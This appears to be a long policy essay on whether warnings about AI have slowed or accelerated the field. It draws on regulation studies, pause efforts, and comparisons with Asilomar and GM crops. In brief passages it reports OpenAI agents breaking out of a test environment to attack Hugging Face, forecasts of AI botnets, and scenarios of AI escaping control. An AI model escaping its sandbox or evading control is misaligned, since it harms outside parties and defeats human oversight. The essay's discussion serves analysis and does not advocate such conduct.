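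The administration and Anthropic were also on bad terms. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A White House official denied that this had anything to do with the June order. But another official told Axios, "They screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that an "attitude fix" might be enough if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blames the order's clumsiness partly on these personal differences.

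The security concern was probably genuine, because the administration also put pressure on OpenAI. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under that pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. OpenAI had no comparable feud with the government, and Altman had sat beside President Trump at a summit nine days earlier. Officials who merely wanted to punish Anthropic would have had little reason to restrict its rival. Distrust of Anthropic does, however, help to explain the 90-minute deadline and the sweeping terms.

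Safety warnings played an indirect part in this. Anthropic had repeatedly warned that Mythos's hacking skills could be dangerous, and officials believed it. But they were worried about hackers and China, whereas people who call for a pause in AI development mostly fear that humans will lose control of it. The administration issued the first American order to restrict a leading model even though its vice president had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

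The direct effect was small. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, after 19 days, and more than 100 American companies and agencies had regained access to Mythos the week before. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the result as a return to the status quo, except that Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release.

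How much the warnings slow AI in the long run depends on how that testing works. An executive order from June asks developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Sharing is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly settled the details in early August and declined to publish them. A month is much shorter than the years a GM crop waits for approval, but it matters more in an industry where rivals release new models every few months. The secret standard also makes it hard for a company to know in advance whether a month will be enough.

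### What patents can show

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper, is the most ambitious attempt to measure whether European rules suppress innovation. Tomić and Dragičević used a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to study three EU initiatives: the data protection law GDPR, the Green Deal on climate, and the AI Act. For each initiative, they compared the average number of patents in the relevant technology before and after, in both the EU and the United States.

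To remove low-quality applications, they then repeated the comparison using only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three.

| Initiative | Patents counted | EU growth | US growth | EU growth, stricter count | US growth, stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (2018) | Privacy technology | 22.6% | 47.4% | 70.9% | 44.2% |
| Green Deal (2019) | Green technology | 20.2% | 3.2% | 20.5% | 8.2% |
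| AI Act (2021 proposal) | Core AI | 97.9% | 78.6% | 126.7% | 104.9% |

EU patenting did not fall in any of the three fields, and AI patenting grew faster in the EU than in the United States. This counts against the crudest version of the claim that European rules kill innovation, although growth alone does not show what would have happened without the rules.

To estimate that counterfactual, Tomić and Dragičević built a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of other countries whose patenting had followed a similar path before the rule was proposed. For AI, the mix was half United States, with smaller shares of Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. If the real EU then fell below the synthetic one, the proposal might be the cause. Instead, the real EU's AI share was 3.8 percentage points higher. They repeated the analysis as if each of 11 other countries had been subject to the proposal instead,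 and found that such differences often appear by chance (p = 0.583). The result is therefore no evidence that the proposal helped, and weak evidence that it did no harm.

A larger problem is that the test dates the AI Act from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and has only one year of data after it. Much of the research behind a patent application filed in 2021 would have started before the proposal, and no company had to obey any part of the Act until 2025. The comparison also ends before ChatGPT came out, so it provides almost no evidence about how the Act affects the kind of AI that people are now arguing about.

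Patents are also a poor measure of this kind of AI. A leading company's most valuable assets are its trained models, its data and its knowledge of how to train the next model, and it usually protects these by keeping them secret. The stricter count would include an invention by a team from France, Germany and the Netherlands but not one by a team from California, Texas and New York, so it measures how international a team is at least as much as how good the invention is.

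Tomić and Dragičević also could not separate the effects of rules from those of subsidies, because the two increased so closely together. The EU spent heavily on computer chips and digital research while it was writing the AI Act. They regard GDPR, which came with no matching subsidy, as the cleanest test of regulation alone. After GDPR, the EU was 4.6 points below the level predicted by the synthetic comparison, although this too could have been chance. The figures are consistent with their conclusion that rules fostered innovation when combined with subsidies, but it is just as reasonable to conclude that subsidies made up for damage done by the rules.

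An analysis of 33 countries over 19 years estimated that regulation explains 1.7 per cent of the gap between European and American spending on research and development as a share of the economy. The range was −4.0 to 9.7 per cent, so the true figure could well be zero or several times larger. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each explained far more. The estimate for regulation is based on a general index of how strictly countries regulate their product markets, which does not measure AI law, data protection law or anything else that followed from a warning about technology.

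Two other studies found clearer damage from regulation. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined about 4 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. After GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. The evidence that GDPR caused this is largely the timing, because the law affected so many apps at once that there was no good comparison group, and some of the apps that disappeared probably had little value. Still, a fall that large is hard to explain without the law. The result is more consistent with the patent figures than it seems, because makers of small apps seldom patent anything, so a law can drive out their products with little effect on patent counts.

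*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, 2023) examines French labour rules that apply once a company has 50 employees. Companies just below that size were less likely to innovate, apparently because growing would have brought them under the rules. The paper estimates that this reduced innovation across the French economy by about 5 per cent, with most of the loss in minor improvements. Exempting small firms from regulation may therefore discourage innovation, since any threshold gives some companies a reason to stay under it. But SB 53's threshold is $500 million in revenue, and a company near that level seems unlikely to turn down customers to avoid publishing a safety plan.

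Both studies concern laws that had nothing to do with fear of powerful AI. The same is true of some delays to AI products in Europe. In 2024, Apple and Meta each held back AI features there and blamed EU rules, but Apple was complaining about a competition law and Meta's main difficulty was with data protection. Companies can fairly say that European regulation has delayed some AI products, but that does not mean warnings about AI catastrophe caused the delays.

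### Asking the companies to stop

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. No leading company announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company in July.

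That April, Altman did say that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during the six months, but this is weak evidence of a pause, because new models take many months to build and companies can train them without telling anyone.

The tone was very different in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Turning that endorsement into an actual limit has proved much harder. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September, alleging that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had already asked the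 government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, though Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. The suit doesn't show that any product was delayed, but it gives company lawyers reason to worry about the kind of coordination Amodei wants.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a more specific plan. According to The Next Web, companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure was perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text.

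Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks by trial and error. Kaplan added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations, even though some were among the most capable in the world. Any limit tied to one number may have the same problem. The companies were still discussing how to measure progress nearly three months after they had agreed to slow it down.

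Companies kept releasing new models in the meantime. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests them, ranked a new Google model first in October and a new OpenAI model second in November. The clearest pause in research is still the two weeks when OpenAI stopped parts of its training after the Hugging Face attack. That pause followed an incident inside the company, and years of warnings had not produced anything similar.

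### Money, progress and use

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer who follows AI forecasting, checked 18 months of forecasts made before 2026 in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that they had generally been too low. If warnings had seriously slowed AI, the forecasts should have been too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, predicting that AI would score 32 per cent on a very hard mathematics test by the end of the year, but models had reached 94 per cent by September. Skilled forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July.

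This rules out a slowdown large enough to offset everything else that was pushing AI forward, but progress might still have been faster without any warnings. Nobody can test that against a comparison group, because every leading company heard the same warnings.

Use has grown more gradually. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Fear may be keeping some of the others from adopting it, but businesses can also have ordinary reasons to wait, such as cost, unreliable answers or no obvious task for AI to do. The figure doesn't show how many are waiting for each reason. Finding out would take a survey that asked firms why they had not adopted AI, and whether they were worried about the catastrophes that safety advocates describe or about more familiar problems with privacy and mistakes.

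### Did the warnings speed AI up?

Some people make the opposite complaint, that those who warned about AI helped create the race they feared. The histories of the leading companies give this some support. Musk and Altman had both publicly expressed worries about superhuman AI when they helped found OpenAI, and similar worries led to the founding of Anthropic. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and gloomiest writers on AI catastrophe, had done more than anyone else to accelerate the technology. Altman said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get its early funding and had influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

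Altman's claim is specific, though he was partly teasing an opponent, and a founder's account of what inspired a company does not measure its influences. People who warned about AI did give early support to companies that now lead the field. Tallinn, for example, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic.

How much difference this made depends on what others would have done. Google had a large AI research group before OpenAI existed, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Someone would probably have built systems like ChatGPT eventually. OpenAI may have brought that forward by a few years, or by much less, by spending heavily on one approach and then releasing the result to the public. No study has produced a credible estimate of how much sooner these systems arrived as a result.

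Warnings can also act as unintended advertising. Herrera and Nolan report that after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, foreign governments and companies were soon clamouring for access because they wanted to find the flaws in their own software before attackers did.

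## How far does the biotechnology record apply to AI?

People on both sides of the AI dispute appeal to biotechnology. Safety advocates cite Asilomar, where scientists who had paused some of their own experiments agreed on rules for restarting them. Critics of precaution cite GM crops, which they see as a useful technology that frightened people kept out of Europe. Each side remembers its case selectively, and AI differs from both cases in ways that change the drawbacks and benefits of limiting it.

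### Asilomar as a model

According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, people invoke the 1975 Asilomar conference whenever a powerful new technology appears, and they have asked of both gene editing and AI whether this is "another Asilomar moment". In January 2017 AI researchers and company leaders met at the same conference centre. The organisers wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that they wanted to discern the field's "shared vision for AI, should it exist". The meeting produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But the principles were not binding, and more than nine years later Dario Amodei was still asking his rivals for an agreement of that kind.

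The 2017 AI meeting was held at Asilomar, like the biologists' meeting in 1975, but the two had little else in common. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an Asilomar as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their research until they can meet to sort out the issues. Very few later meetings fit that definition, and the AI meeting doesn't, because nobody there had stopped their research. The biologists in 1975 wanted to get back to their experiments, which gave them a strong reason to reach an agreement by the last morning.

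The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that worries about advanced AI, had already commissioned a check on whether the admiring story of Asilomar was true (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Grace concluded in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) that the feared dangers were close to non-existent, but that scientists may still have been right to worry given what they knew at the time. Grace found two main differences between AI and gene splicing. Fewer eminent scientists were worried about AI, and its dangers seemed at least fifteen years off, whereas the biologists could do the experiments in question immediately. Both differences have shrunk since 2015. Two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award now give warnings about AI, and Amodei's forecast of a lasting botnet is for only 6 to 12 months ahead.

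Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha think the story is misleading for another reason. In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, they call the popular version "Asilomar-in-memory", a myth in which wise scientists foresaw the risks and dealt with them. The real meeting excluded ethics and biological weapons, barely mentioned ecology, and did not consider releasing engineered organisms on purpose. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Jasanoff and her colleagues see the long fight over GM crops as the public reopening the questions Asilomar left out. On this view, AI companies that agree among themselves which dangers count can expect a similar fight later.

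They are right about what the 1975 meeting omitted, but the organisers had a reason. Two of them, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, told Grace that the meeting succeeded largely because they kept it to scientific questions. The fiftieth anniversary meeting, in February 2025, gives their view some support, because it heard from many more people and settled much less. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) describes how 300 people from six continents, including activists and members of Indigenous groups, discussed everything from mirror life to who should profit from biotechnology. They could not agree on a single statement for each theme, so they issued 27 "entreaties". Each needed the support of only 10 per cent of those attending, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The most detailed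 one concerned the use of AI in biotechnology. Even this meeting hardly discussed gain-of-function research, although its organisers had proposed it as a topic.

### GM crops as a warning

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation implicitly compared AI with GM crops when it listed campaigners against GM food as Luddites alongside Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The European record gives critics of precaution a good argument. Ministers halted approvals of GM crops without finding any particular crop unsafe, field trials fell by three quarters, and most of that research never returned. A government that stopped approving AI models without a clear idea of what evidence would change its mind could expect a similar loss of research.

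Jasanoff and her colleagues draw a different lesson from the same crops, which they call a case of "how not to handle the introduction of a revolutionary new technology". They blame developers and officials for introducing the crops with too little public discussion. The two lessons are compatible, since the halt was expensive but might never have happened if shoppers had trusted the authorities and seen some benefit to themselves.

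Some people who take AI risk seriously have also compared AI with genetic engineering. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, objected that labels such as "luddite" make the whole debate over AI look illegitimate. Eden claimed that experts agree much more than the public debate suggests, both about genetic engineering and about when human-level AI will arrive. The comparison is awkward for a safety advocate because most experts on GM crops agree that the crops people eat are safe. Agreement about when a technology will arrive is also not evidence that it will be dangerous.

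### Differences that affect the outcome

Biologists could reassure themselves about gene splicing partly because they kept using the same bacterium, the K-12 strain, which hardly changed, so each year's results added to what they knew. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a test showing that one model cannot do something dangerous is weak evidence about the next. But testing software is much quicker than testing a virus, and developers can run thousands of trials before they release a model. This favours repeated testing of each new model over a single long moratorium, because the evidence gathered during a moratorium might be out of date by the time it ended. The testing has to be secure, though, because even a small trial can cause trouble outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

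The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for most of the research. No single funder has that hold over AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers. That makes voluntary limits harder to enforce and strengthens the argument that others will go ahead anyway. But Grace reports that biotechnology companies, which the guidelines did not bind, followed them more strictly than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money for safety. Scientists also feared lawsuits. On the last night at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin told them how they and their universities might be held liable if their research hurt someone, and the talk frightened many of them into supporting recommendations the next morning. Making AI companies legally liable for serious harm might therefore do some of what the NIH did with grants.

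The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that scientists would find a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's harder to reach today. Their field was small in 1975, and they faced less competition and commercial pressure. AI companies are under far more commercial pressure, and their wealth makes breaking an agreement more tempting. But fewer companies lead the field than there were laboratories splicing genes, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate and monitor. Cobb is gloomier, writing that once large financial interests are involved "it is already too late to do much to restrict development". But Monsanto and DuPont had spent billions of dollars on seed companies by the time European shoppers and ministers closed most of the European market to their GM crops.

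Whether people can undo a mistake depends on how a company releases its model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone in an evening, which nobody could have done with an escaped microbe. A downloaded model is more like the microbe, and an AI system that copied itself across other people's computers would be worse still. A model that runs only on the company's own machines therefore warrants lighter rules than one that anyone can download, at least while the company can still shut it down.

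Grace gives the example of dangerous organisms that escape from laboratories about once a month, where better procedures would halve the chance of an escape. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the procedures prevent half the stomach aches, but if an escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month. A safety measure that works half the time is therefore very useful against AI-assisted fraud, which happens repeatedly, but much less useful against a catastrophe that only has to happen once. Safety advocates who fear such a catastrophe need much stronger measures than the reporting rules that governments have passed so far, and those measures would also do more harm if the fear is mistaken.

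People who warn about AI can gain from restrictions if they run the leading companies, whereas the scientists of 1974 postponed their own experiments. But commercial interests were involved then too. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified to discover a few weeks before Asilomar that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly moved to patent a key gene-splicing technique. If the news had come out, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich, a suspicion that AI executives already face openly.

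Self-interest can also make people too relaxed about the risks of their own work. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed that scientists thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. According to Grace, Robert Pollack, who first objected to Berg's plan, has described a "shade" that comes over people's eyes when a problem affects their own work, and said he would probably have explained away his concerns in the same position. AI developers may have the same blind spot, which is a good reason for outsiders to judge each company's models.

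AI also benefits its users much sooner than GM crops did. Shoppers got nothing obvious from maize that killed caterpillars, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to fix a computer program sees the result within minutes. A consumer revolt of the European kind is therefore less likely, and a government that restricted AI would be taking away something people already use. But the people who benefit from AI are not always the ones it harms. A town that gets a new data centre, or a worker who fears losing a job, may feel much as European shoppers did in 1999, so useful products may not protect companies from public anger.

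### What has happened to the warnings so far

The dispute over the safety of gene splicing faded after researchers did years of experiments without harm and biologists could explain why K-12, the laboratory strain of E. coli, was unlikely to cause an epidemic. AI researchers have no comparable general explanation of why a very capable system would stay under control. Evidence is accumulating for some specific warnings about AI and against others.

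One of the earliest practical tests was GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent paragraphs. In February 2019 OpenAI announced it but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. Some researchers dismissed the caution as a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

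The critics were largely right about GPT-2 itself, since it did not lead to the feared surge in fake news. But OpenAI had not claimed that harm was certain, and its mistake only delayed the full release of a text generator by nine months. The staged release is the AI case most like gene splicing, because the developers set a temporary limit, looked for harm and relaxed the limit when they found little. The experience with GPT-2 was a poor guide to later models, which were much more capable and which people have used for fraud and disinformation.

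Another failed warning was about jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the work better within five years, but hospitals still need them. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, used this failure as an argument against "doomerism" two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The failure is a fair reason to doubt Hinton's judgement of how quickly employers would replace people. But predicting the end of a profession is very different from predicting that people will lose control of AI, and one failed prediction is not enough to establish a track record.

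Forecasts of AI's capabilities, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd found that the public and skilled forecasters had expected too little, that AI experts had done somewhat better, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a great open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

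The forecasters got some things right. Most of them expected no large effects on employment or the size of the economy by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a separate set of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the median forecast was close on most tests. On a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, for example, forecasters expected a score of 40 per cent and the best model got 40.7. The one large error was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This underestimate matters because hacking is one of the AI abilities people worry about most.

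Some of the people who forecast AI's abilities well also expect it to be catastrophic. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, described very rapid progress, and in one of its two endings AI wipes out humanity. By Todd's account, AI has since developed 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario described. The scenario forecast annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. This is a good reason to listen to these forecasters about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but it does not show that such AI will kill anyone. For that, an AI system would also have to pursue goals that conflict with people's interests and prevent anyone from stopping it, and a correct forecast of revenue or test scores is not evidence for either.

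The difference between ability and harm is clearest in biology. AI models do very well on written biology tests, so researchers and governments worried that the models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, about half of the participants could use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

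Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give novices the skills of virologists, and that a high score on a written test can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

The result is less reassuring about smaller effects. With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out that AI had more than doubled people's chances of success, or that it had cut them sharply. The group with AI also got further on nearly all the intermediate steps. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. They chose this analysis after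 seeing the data, which is another reason for caution. Companies have since released much more capable models, so someone would need to repeat the trial with those models before using it to dismiss warnings about them.

Warnings about cyberattacks have held up better. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks. Software companies were finding far more flaws in their products, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A critic could have cited this lack of evidence to call the warning alarmist. Three weeks later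 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). If that is right, these attacks were already rising when Horne spoke, but the evidence came later.

Some of the details also support critics of precaution. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and their tools gave them no new abilities. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it mainly hurt organisations that had neglected basic security. The remedy may be to fix old software more quickly rather than to limit AI. However, some attackers were using cheap, capable models that anyone can download and no company can now withdraw. The NCSC was also judging its own forecast, so separate figures from insurers or the police would strengthen the case.

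The largest warnings remain untested. Nobody has seen an AI system take over the internet or escape human control for good, and the Hugging Face attack was much smaller than either. Some nearer-term forecasts have dates. If Amodei is right about the botnet, AI systems should be capable of building one by September 2027. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years of November 2026. Checking these forecasts will show whether the forecasters understand how AI could be used to cause damage. But an attack on a power station, or two years without any attack, would be only weak evidence about whether AI could end civilisation.
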